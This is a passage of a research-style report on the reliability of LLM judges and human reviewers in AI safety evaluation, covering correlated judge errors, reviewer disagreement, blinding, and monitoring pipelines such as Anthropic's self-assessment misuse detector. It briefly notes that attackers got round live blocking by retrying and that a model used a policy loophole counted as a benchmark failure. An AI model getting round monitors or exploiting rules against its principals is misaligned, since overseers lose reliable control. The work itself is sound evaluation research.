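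The labels may favor GPT-4o. One person scored each response, and two more reviewed it only if the scores from that person, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek judge spanned more than two points. The reviewers didn't see the models' scores, but the procedure still resembles discrepant analysis, because a mistake shared by the first scorer and both models would never be reviewed. The Llama Guard 3 baseline may also not have had a fair test, since its kappa was −0.006 on HAJailBench, compared with 0.79 in *What Counts as Attack Success?*.

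Some evaluators use a panel of models to decide which outputs people should read. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) hid harmful requests in short cyberpunk stories and asked 26 models for a literary analysis. Three open models labeled each response safe or unsafe, and their majority vote became the provisional label. By this measure, 71.3% of the attacks succeeded.

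The paper gives two different accounts of which responses people reviewed. In one passage, they reviewed every response on which the judges disagreed. In another, they reviewed only responses that lacked a two-out-of-three majority or were flagged as uncertain. Three judges choosing between two labels always produce a majority unless one of them fails to answer, so under the second account, the majority vote would decide nearly every 2–1 split without human review.

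People also independently rated a random 5% of the responses. With 40 stories and 26 models, that is about 52 responses. This sample was the main safeguard against mistakes that all three judges shared. If the judges were unanimously wrong about 3% of all responses, the sample would have about a 20% chance of containing none of those mistakes.

### How much judges' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options per question, they would have matched 33% of the time if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. When judges have only two safety labels to choose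 from, two judges that are both wrong about an output always give it the same label.

In Kohli's study, the nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, so the other eight added almost nothing. On a second dataset, the panel was less accurate than its best member, at 77.7% compared with 84.2%.

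Mixing developers didn't remove the correlation between judges. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Ambiguity explains a little of the overlap. Many of these items may be ambiguous, so a shared "error" could be a reasonable reading that most of the 100 people did not choose. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose to 2.67, still far below nine.

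*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that a much larger panel did no better. Its 32 judges, run on the same kinds of items, had an effective number between 1.97 and 2.23. The paper also tested a different panel on 1,000 online comments that people had labeled for toxicity, a task closer to safety evaluation. That panel was equivalent to 2.84 people, based on a comparison of the variety of the judges' errors with the variety among human labels.

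Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On a general benchmark, the judges' average accuracy was 92%, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about safety, average accuracy was 71% and the majority vote's was 68%. The judges' errors on those pairs had a correlation of 0.60, which made the three judges equivalent to 1.37 independent ones.

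A three-judge panel can be less accurate than its average member because majority voting corrects an error only when one judge makes it alone. When two judges share an error, they outvote the one that was right. With 300 pairs, a three-point gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the vote helped.

Ignoring shared errors can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues ran significance tests on sets of 100 comparisons. Five small open models each voted twice on every comparison, under different prompts, for a total of 1,000 votes per set. When every vote counted as a separate observation, 79% of the sets gave a significant result, compared with 52% when each comparison counted once. Evaluators should therefore base the margin of error for a panel's rate on the number of outputs, however many judges vote.

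The clearest evidence from security comes from *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026), in which six models judged 1,468 C and C++ functions. All six flagged the same 103 safe functions as vulnerable and missed the same 37 real flaws.

Independent errors can't plausibly explain those numbers. If half the functions were safe, all six models flagged the same 14% of the safe ones and missed the same 5% of the vulnerable ones. With independent errors, the average model would have to flag at least 72% of safe functions and miss at least 61% of vulnerable ones, which would be much worse than guessing.

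Hu and colleagues attribute the false alarms to pattern matching, in which a model reacts to features common in vulnerable code without working out whether the code is unsafe. Their automated audit found a reasoning error behind 98% of the verdicts on the 103 functions, but this is weak evidence because the audit found errors about as often behind correct verdicts. A comparison of 777 vulnerable functions with their patched versions is more convincing. In 32% of the pairs, the audit found exactly the same reasoning errors for both versions, so removing the flaw had not changed how the model misread the code.

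The models saw only part of each program, which may explain some of their unanimous mistakes. For one type of flaw, a resource that is never released, they flagged 73% of safe functions, often because the release could have been in code they couldn't see. Judges that lack the same information can make the same mistake even if they are otherwise different.

### Choosing judges that differ

Since shared errors limit a panel, an evaluator can try to choose judges whose errors differ. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two members, ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were still 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, because the strong judges had been duplicating one another.

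Hossain and colleagues got a larger gain by mixing strong and weak models. On the safety pairs, a majority vote of six leading models was 67.3% accurate, and adding five small open models raised accuracy to 71.3%. On the general benchmark, the mixed panel reached 91.5%, below the 93.3% of the three strongest models. Adding weaker judges made the errors more varied in both cases, but it improved on the best panel only where the strong models were not much more accurate than the weaker ones.

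A low correlation can also be misleading, because it is an average over all pairs of judges and can hide a group that fails together. Hossain and colleagues simulated cases in which judges that favor a response because of its position all failed together. As they raised the share of such cases to 20%, the panel's effective number appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0 while its majority decisions got worse.

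*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) studied pairs of reviewers rather than voting panels. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors, and reviewers listed the errors they found. An error counted as found if either of two reviews caught it (an any-flag rule).

Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the 150 planted errors (43%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (57%), a statistically significant improvement. But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Song's results therefore don't show whether the improvement came from using a different model or a stronger one.

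Results also depended on the kind of work. A fresh session of Claude had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on code but a much lower one on the tutorials. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, scored no higher overall than Claude reviewing its own work, so being a different model wasn't enough to make it a useful reviewer.

Even in the mixed pair, the two reviews missed many of the same errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, whereas independent reviews would have found about 96. These figures depend on an automatic matcher that could credit a finding that pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem. The reported pair was also at the top of the range for mixed pairs, which found 45% to 57% of the errors across all the repeated runs. Pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.

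A second reviewer finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. In a typical session by either model, only about 30% of findings matched a planted error, though some of the others may have been real, unplanted errors.

### What agreement is good for

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested whether judges that agree are more likely to be right. It gives each output a concordance score:

concordance = 1 + p × log₂ p + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

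Here p is the share of judges that flag the output. The score is 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a 3–1 split scores only 0.19. For several of the harmful requests, the average score was close to 1 even though the judges consistently contradicted the human labels.

The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on outputs that all the others had mislabeled. If errors were independent, a judge would be as accurate on these outputs as it was overall. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall but only 17% to 30% accurate on these outputs. The sample exaggerates the problem because it contains only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged.

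Kohli's items had no such filter, and the panel was more accurate on them when its judges agreed. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Reviewing only the disputed items would have covered about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but it would have meant reading two-thirds of the set. Disputes can be much rarer in safety data. The eight judges in *What Counts as Attack Success?* disagreed on 11% of responses, and those included 81% of the successful attacks.

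Disagreement among judges is therefore a good way to find ambiguous outputs, but agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items they all agreed on, while nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. In the study by Hu and colleagues, a rule that sent only disputed items to people would have accepted the false alarms on all 103 safe functions and missed all 37 flaws.

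## How human reviewers disagree and how their disputes are settled

Sending disputed outputs to human reviewers works only if the reviewers can settle the disputes, and they disagree about safety labels too. When they do, someone has to choose which answer becomes the reference label. That choice affects every error rate that evaluators then calculate for an automated judge.

### How far people agree

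Most labeling projects have three to five people rate each item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) had 123 people in the US rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations for each conversation, and a single "yes" made that person's rating unsafe. Removing 19 raters for poor work left 36,400 ratings, of which about 33% were unsafe, 6% were unsure and the rest were safe.

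In-house safety experts also labeled the conversations, and they disagreed with the raters' majority label on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. The experts therefore labeled 26 percentage points more of the conversations unsafe than the majority did. Kappa between the two sets of labels is at most about 0.36, whatever share the experts labeled unsafe. A judge that reproduced the majority label perfectly would match the experts on only 66% of conversations.

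Some of this gap may come from the majority rule, which labels a conversation "safe" even when 45% of raters consider it unsafe. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so their labels may reflect closer knowledge of company policy as much as a better understanding of harm.

Hired labelers agreed much more closely with the researchers in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, at 95%. They only had to rate how far an output complied with a request, which is a narrower question than whether a conversation is unsafe in any of 16 ways.

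Agreement varies just as widely between people with similar roles. The table adds three datasets from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), collected to compare language models with human annotators.

| What people labeled | Reviewers | Items | Agreement | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One named weakness in code | 2 | 108 | 97% | 0.94 | *Persistent Human Feedback* |
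| Weaknesses in code that no tool had flagged | 2 | 90 | 83% | 0.62 | *SECDRIFT* |
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 1,008 | 86% | 0.74 | Calderon and colleagues |
| Emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers | 4 experts | 880 | 69% | 0.53 | Calderon and colleagues |
| Which of two chatbot conversations is better | 3 experts | 120 | 66% | 0.49 | Calderon and colleagues |

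Experts agreed less about emotional support than crowd workers did about restaurant reviews, so hiring experts doesn't guarantee agreement on a harder question. The kappas aren't strictly comparable, though, because the tasks have different numbers of categories and different mixes of labels.

Aroyo and colleagues also compared how much raters agreed within racial and ethnic groups. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did, as measured by inter-rater reliability. White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least when agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. The results may differ because reliability measures usually correct for chance agreement and this share doesn't. The groups were small, from 13 multiracial to 25 White raters. High agreement within a group also doesn't show that its labels differ from another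 group's, since raters in both groups could agree on the same labels.

With few reviewers, the final label depends partly on who is assigned. Suppose 40% of a large pool would call an output harmful and the rest would call it safe. A single reviewer drawn at random would label it harmful 40% of the time, a majority of three 35% of the time and a majority of five 32% of the time. Repeating the labeling with new people could easily reverse the label, even if nobody made a mistake.

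### Why reviewers disagree

Carelessness is the easiest cause to fix. A second look usually corrects a label that someone gave without reading the last paragraph. The raters Aroyo and colleagues removed included some who worked suspiciously fast (the median was two minutes per conversation) and some who gave every conversation the same label. But removing raters for unusual answers can exclude sincere ones, because someone who really considered all 350 conversations unsafe would look just like someone clicking through them. Aroyo and colleagues write that researchers still need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from noise.

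Other disputes arise because one reviewer lacks the necessary knowledge. Someone who has never seen an open-redirect attack may accept the flawed redirect code that CodeQL and Semgrep both missed. Adjudication works well here because a security specialist can demonstrate the flaw by writing an address that exploits it. But if neither reviewer knows about the attack, both will label the code secure, and there will be no dispute to adjudicate.

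Careful, well-informed reviewers can disagree when the criteria are unclear. One DICES question covers replies that engage in or downplay "any controversial topic". If a chatbot neutrally outlines both sides of the abortion debate, one rater could count that as engaging in the topic and another could see nothing wrong. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which lack the context needed to tell what the speaker meant, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". An adjudicator can choose a reading for one output, but the same dispute will return until someone rewrites the guideline and reviewers relabel the outputs it affects.

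Reviewers can still disagree because their values differ. Two people can understand every reference in a joke about an ethnic group and apply the same definition of hateful content, yet disagree about whether the joke is hateful. An adjudicator can assign a label, but that only decides which reviewer's view to use.

Anthropic's *TASTE* benchmark (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) counts the causes of disagreement among reviewers of research proposals, not harmful outputs. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by a language model, then discussed their differences in pairs. Another model, Claude Fable 5, used summaries of the discussions to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

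| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight given to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer its prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, gaps in knowledge, confusing text and unclear prompts account for 37% of the disagreements, and rereading, sharing facts or writing more clearly could have prevented them. Another 21% came from different priorities, and these are the closest to differences of value. Disagreements over safety labels may have a different mix of causes, since reviewers of a chatbot's reply rarely have to predict how an experiment will turn out.

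### What each procedure costs and hides

Suppose reviewers spend two minutes on each output, the median in DICES. One person would then need about 33 hours to label 1,000 outputs.

In independent double labeling, two people label every output without seeing each other's answers, which takes twice as much labeling time as using one person. The evaluator calculates their agreement before anyone changes a label. This measures how reliable the labels are, but it doesn't settle disputes or reveal errors that both people make.

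Adding a third reviewer to break ties takes little time. If the first two reviewers of 1,000 outputs agree that 30 are harmful and split on another 60, the third needs only two hours to settle the splits. But that person alone then decides whether the rate of harmful outputs is 3%, 9% or something in between, and the final labels don't show which outputs needed a tie-break. An evaluator can reduce one person's influence by rotating the third reviewer, and can show how much depends on the tie-breaks by publishing the number of splits.

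Having both reviewers discuss a disputed label until they agree takes more of their time, but it can uncover a misreading that a tie-breaking vote would override without revealing. It can also favor the more confident or senior reviewer, since a junior reviewer may give in to a supervisor without being persuaded. The dissent is then missing from the final data unless the evaluator saved the original labels. A written reason for every changed label would help show whether reviewers changed it because of a fact or just to end the discussion.

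Some teams send disputes to a senior expert, such as the faculty member in *Persistent Human Feedback*. An expert costs more per hour but can answer specialist questions and will label disputed outputs consistently. However, if the expert's standard is idiosyncratic, those labels will all reflect it.

In DICES, one expert labeled each conversation and five others then verified the label. If the five could see the first expert's label, their approval is weaker evidence than five independent labels would have been.

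### The discussion stage in TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested whether discussion improves labels. Four researchers each scored the proposals alone, spending about 18 minutes per prompt. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about 12 minutes per prompt and revised their scores. The 45 prompts took about 54 person-hours of individual scoring and 36 person-hours of discussion.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, because researchers within a pair had just talked and would naturally agree more. Each researcher also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

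| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and a filter that kept only strongly confident preferences together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Choosing between two proposals at random would give about 50%. The filter alone accounts for 6 of the 15 points. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, but agreement among strongly confident preferences rose from 59% to 68%. Those figures come from 76 preferences before discussion and 65 after, so few that the difference could be due to chance.

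Averaging the scores the two partners gave before talking produced 57% agreement, so combining their opinions without a discussion didn't help either. If the gain is real, it came from the discussion.

The filter kept only 65 of 353 preferences. Such filtering suits a benchmark, whose designers can choose clear cases. It would bias an estimate of how often a model produces harmful outputs, because the outputs that are hardest to label would be dropped, as they were in Bosco and Srinivasan's audit.

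TASTE didn't require reviewers to agree. In one discussion, a researcher favored a proposal as a simple first step, while her partner disliked it for lacking novelty. They kept opposite rankings, although she softened hers and gave the two leading proposals equal scores. Requiring consensus would have left one of these views unrecorded.

### Hiding the judge's verdict

A reviewer who sees an automated verdict first may defer to it, which psychologists call automation bias. Even moderate automation bias would make a judge look much more accurate than it is. In the running example, the judge makes 48 errors on 1,000 outputs. If a reviewer who would have labeled every output correctly alone sees the judge's verdicts and accepts half of its errors, the judge will appear to have made only 24.

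| | Independent reviewer | Reviewer who accepts half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs labeled harmful | 50 | 64 |
| Apparent misses | 10 | 5 |
| Apparent false alarms | 38 | 19 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 92% |
| Apparent precision | 51% | 76% |

Adding reviewers wouldn't solve this if they all saw the same verdicts, because the verdicts would bias them all in the same direction. The reviewers would also agree with one another more often, which would make the labels look more reliable even though the reviewers were judging less independently.

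Hiding the judge's verdict from reviewers prevents this. The evaluator mixes flagged and unflagged outputs in random order and deletes the judge's labels, scores and explanations. Hiding the name of the model that produced each output, the type of attack and other reviewers' labels also helps. Reviewers record their own labels before anyone compares them with the judge's.

A reviewer who sees only flagged outputs and knows how they were chosen also knows the judge's verdict on each one, so the review can't be fully blind. Mixing in unflagged outputs fixes this. The problem is milder when reviewers see only disputed outputs, because they know that the judges disagreed on each one but not which judge gave which label.

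An evaluator can run a small experiment to measure how far reviewers drift toward the automated judge's verdicts. Two randomly chosen groups of reviewers label the same outputs, and only one group sees the verdicts. If the group that sees them agrees with the judge more often, the extra agreement comes from seeing the verdicts. Including some verdicts known to be wrong would show how often reviewers accept the judge's errors.

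Hiding who wrote something can matter as much as hiding a verdict. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals written by a language model into a real selection process without telling the reviewers. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Two proposals are too few to show how well models write them, but the reviewers couldn't have favored or penalized a model they didn't know about.

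### When an output has no single right label

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that outputs often have no single correct label, although all of these procedures assume that they do. They call an item indeterminate if its criteria allow several valid interpretations, so that a rater could consider more than one label reasonable.

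Reviewers are usually told to pick one label, which hides whether they would also have accepted another. Suppose 100 people review a violent joke, of whom 40 consider only "safe" reasonable, 25 consider only "harmful" reasonable and 35 would accept either. The share of "harmful" labels will be 25% if those 35 all pick "safe" and 60% if they all pick "harmful", so the majority label can change without anyone interpreting the joke differently.

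When reviewers and judges must each choose one label, a judge with the same mix of interpretations as the reviewers can look less accurate than one that interprets outputs differently but shares the reviewers' leaning toward certain labels. Guerdan and colleagues tested this effect on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. The judges that looked best under forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by a method that let people select every label they found reasonable.

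An early version of the paper *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) shows that information missing from human ratings can change which model appears to agree with people most. It compared five language models on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One of the rating options was in effect "not toxic or hard to say", so nobody knows how many of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If up to 20% would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's decisions most often, but if 30% or 40% would have, Mistral Small did.

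Adding a "could be either" option removes much of this uncertainty. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three without it. Random rater error affected the choice of judge less than forcing raters to pick one label did, because it lowered every judge's score in much the same way. But random error could still substantially change the estimated share of toxic outputs.

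This is also a problem for prediction-powered inference and the Rogan-Gladen correction, which rely on human labels and so will reproduce any bias that the forced choice introduced.

Even when reviewers disagree, a company must either block a response or show it, and a benchmark needs a rule for what counts as a failure. Guerdan and colleagues suggest making the decision explicit. The evaluator chooses a cutoff τ as a matter of policy, and an output counts as harmful if at least that share of reviewers would call it harmful. A cutoff of 50% gives the familiar majority rule. A lower cutoff would suit instructions for making a weapon, because letting them through is much worse than blocking a harmless reply.

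Even with a fixed cutoff, a single rating per item poorly predicts what the whole population of reviewers would decide. In the simulations, the decision based on one rating differed from the population's decision on 30% of items.

### Reporting how the votes were distributed

Evaluators can take a middle course by publishing the distribution of labels along with the final label. If five people label each of 1,000 outputs, for example, evaluators would report how many of the five chose each label for each output.

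| Reviewers who call the output harmful | Outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 860 |
| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 |

The rate of harmful outputs is 14% if one vote is enough, 5% if a majority is required and 2% if the vote must be unanimous. Readers who disagree with the evaluator's cutoff can apply their own. Of the 50 outputs labeled harmful by majority, 30 had at least one dissenting vote.

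The same automated judge can look too strict or too lenient depending on how many human votes it takes to label an output harmful. Suppose the judge flags exactly the 80 outputs that at least two people called harmful. Under the majority rule, 30 of those flags are false alarms and the judge misses no harmful outputs. If one vote is enough, all 80 flags are correct, but the judge misses 60 other harmful outputs.

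A distribution of votes doesn't separate minority views from mistakes. If every reviewer accidentally clicked "harmful" on 1% of safe outputs, about 45 of the 60 outputs with a single "harmful" vote could be mistakes. The distribution also describes only the people who took part, so a balanced pool like the one in DICES may give different results from five colleagues in one office.

The main drawback is the time required, about 167 hours to collect five labels for each of 1,000 outputs at two minutes per label. Evaluators could instead collect several labels for only a random sample of outputs and use it to estimate how much the reported rate depends on the cutoff.

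### Testing whether a language model can replace a reviewer

If people disagree with one another, it may be unfair to demand that a judge match them perfectly. The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, instead asks whether a language model represents a group of reviewers as well as one of its own members does. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. The test then works as follows:

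1. Set aside one annotator, and use the remaining annotators' labels as the standard.
2. For each item, calculate how many of the remaining annotators the model agrees with, and how many the excluded annotator agrees with.
3. Calculate ρ(model), the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the excluded annotator, and ρ(human), the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both.
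4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the human's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests.

The model beats an annotator if the data support:

ρ(model) > ρ(human) − ε

A model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is than a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for other trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Nearly every model they tested passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. A pass therefore means little unless the evaluator explains the choice of ε.

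At least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets under some prompt. None of the datasets contained harmful outputs labeled for safety, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old. The closest task to safety labeling was rating the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. GPT-4o passed it overall, but every model failed on four of the ten qualities that people rated. Those four often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of the teenager's situation.

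The ordinary version of the test can fail badly when harm is rare. Suppose three experts label 100 outputs and agree that 5 are harmful and 95 are safe. A judge that flags nothing ties with each expert on the 95 safe outputs and loses on the other 5, so its share is 0.95 and the expert's is 1.00. The gap of 0.05 is small enough that, with an allowance of 0.2 or even 0.1, the judge would significantly beat all three experts and pass without finding any harmful outputs. Calderon and colleagues provide a modified version for unbalanced labels, which safety evaluators would usually need.

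When people disagree a lot, the remaining annotators are an inconsistent standard, and the model will probably fail the test. Calderon and colleagues consider this useful because it may alert researchers to unclear guidelines or unsuitable annotators. For a safety evaluator, a failed test doesn't necessarily show that the model is a bad judge.

The test still requires some human labels because they are its only standard. If all the annotators overlook the same flaw, a model that also overlooks it will do well. Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal model under their test always predicts the majority label, so a perfect score doesn't mean that a model reflects minority views.

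Each new setting needs its own test. Three people labeling 100 outputs produce 300 labels, so testing five types of harmful request separately would take 1,500. If only one suitable expert is available, as may happen in chemical weapons, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less specialized annotators and testing whether they or the model come closer to the expert's labels. The result then depends entirely on the expert's labels being correct.

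## Labeling pipelines in use at developers and evaluators

AI developers, and companies that build products on their models, routinely run automated judges on safety tests before a release and on live conversations afterward. Their publications include descriptions of who labels what and measurements such as a judge's error rates. A careful procedure can still produce wrong labels, and a measured error rate can be wrong if the reference labels used to calculate it are wrong.

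### Stated practice

Anthropic uses safety evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. Its November guide to designing, running and reporting them, *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. The definition covers both harmful requests and innocent questions with risky answers, such as the right dose of a drug. A judge that only looks for refusals would not work for the second kind, because it would have to check whether the dose is correct. The guide also says that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it" and that good evaluations are hard to build.

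In an account of its safeguards, Anthropic says that its own models grade Claude's responses, "with human review as an additional check for accuracy". This could mean reviewing random, flagged or disputed responses, but only a random sample would give an unbiased estimate of the judge's misses. In an older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, Anthropic says that human reviewers audit the automated systems and decide edge cases.

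Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks applicants to a $5 million grant program to define a pass and a fail precisely, and to count both harmful responses and unnecessary refusals as failures. If only harmful responses counted, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Even a precise definition can produce a label that people dispute. In its guide to testing agents, Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark, an earlier tau2-bench task, marked this as a failure, but Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer. The airline might well call it a failure too. The guide allows several graders for one task, so an evaluator could score policy compliance and helpfulness to the customer separately.

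The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to find such problems before it finalizes a test. It typically has people or AI systems answer the questions, then revises the questions and grading guidance together, and repeats this two or three times. AISI expects automated graders to agree more with experts as models improve, but doubts evaluators will ever be able to skip describing what a correct answer contains.

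Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google has published advice on auditing LLM judges. Google recommends running a judge repeatedly on the same output, comparing its verdicts with experts' using a measure that corrects for chance, and running at least two models to see where they disagree. Only the comparison with experts tests whether the labels are right, because a judge can repeat its own mistake and two models can make the same one.

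Asking people to validate a judge doesn't help much if they can't tell what they are validating. *Claude's new auto eval tool* (Husain, 2026) describes a trial of an Anthropic tool that builds evaluations. The trial used conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. The two testers had to choose one of the tool's suggested failures before they had read any conversations, and were later asked to approve judgments without enough context. In a report, their approval would have looked like human validation. This was one informal trial on a task unrelated to safety.

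### Anthropic's self-assessment system

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a judge that Anthropic has used since June to find misuse of Claude. After Claude answers a user, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because Claude's processing of the conversation is still in memory.

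On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is a prompted language model that also makes mistakes, so the 78% measures agreement with its flags, not the share of harmful conversations that self-assessment catches.

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and that the stronger classifier catches 800 of them and also flags 200 safe ones. Suppose also that the 1% false-alarm rate is measured against that classifier's labels, so self-assessment flags 1% of the conversations the classifier leaves unflagged.

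| Stronger classifier's verdict | Truly harmful | Truly safe | Flagged by self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 98,800 | 990 |

Of the 780 shared flags, anywhere from 580 to all 780 could be harmful conversations, depending on how many of the classifier's 200 false alarms they include. The 990 other flags look like false alarms by self-assessment, but they could include up to 200 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. The published figures are therefore consistent with a true sensitivity for self-assessment anywhere from 58% to 98%.

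Anthropic's training method makes shared errors more likely. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote the example assessments from which Claude learned. Later training rewarded Claude for giving priority scores close to that model's. If the classifier in the test was the same model or a closely related one, Claude would get credit for copying its mistakes.

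Larger models did much better by this measure, with the share of violations caught at a 1% false-alarm rate rising from about 16% to 96% across four model sizes, according to 凤凰网. In another test, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Detection of the missing category barely fell, so Claude probably hadn't just memorized the categories it saw in training. The test doesn't measure how many violations both Claude and its teacher would miss.

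Self-assessment caught 94% of the high-priority conversations but 78% of all the conversations the stronger classifier flagged, so it caught a smaller share of the rest. If high-priority conversations made up half of the stronger classifier's flags, self-assessment would have caught 62% of the others. If they made up a fifth, it would have caught 74% of the others.

Anthropic's self-assessment system groups each day's flags by organization and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team. It doesn't block conversations as they happen. In a test, blocking lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which messages triggered a block and try again.

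Grouping conversations by account can make up for errors on single conversations. An account with 20 harmful conversations would get about 16 flags at a 78% detection rate. An innocent account with 100 conversations would get one flag on average at a 1% false-alarm rate, with about an 8% chance of three or more if the errors were independent. But someone whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as a security researcher, could trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, so human review still matters.

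凤凰网 reports that the system uncovered more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and that Anthropic sent the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Zhang and colleagues write that the system revealed some large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. These findings show that self-assessment adds to Anthropic's other monitoring, but they can't establish how much misuse remains undetected.

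### Synthetic tests and live traffic

Anthropic has also published error rates for a classifier that detects questions about nuclear weapons. In a preliminary test on synthetic conversations, it caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2% of all conversations correctly. The reference labels came with the conversations, whose status Anthropic describes as known.

These three figures imply that about 73% of the test conversations were dangerous. With no false alarms, the 3.8% of labels that were wrong must all have been misses, and the classifier missed 5.2% of the dangerous conversations (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73). Real traffic is very different, and Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare.

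Anthropic takes the result to suggest that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate discussions. But a test with no false alarms in 100 safe conversations would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. Because dangerous conversations are so rare, even a rate of 0.1% could produce more false alarms than correct flags.

Live traffic gives much better information about false alarms. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that blocks dangerous answers about subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. A detector that uses little compute monitors Claude's internal activity in every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a stronger combination of classifiers. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, compared with 0.38% for the first version.

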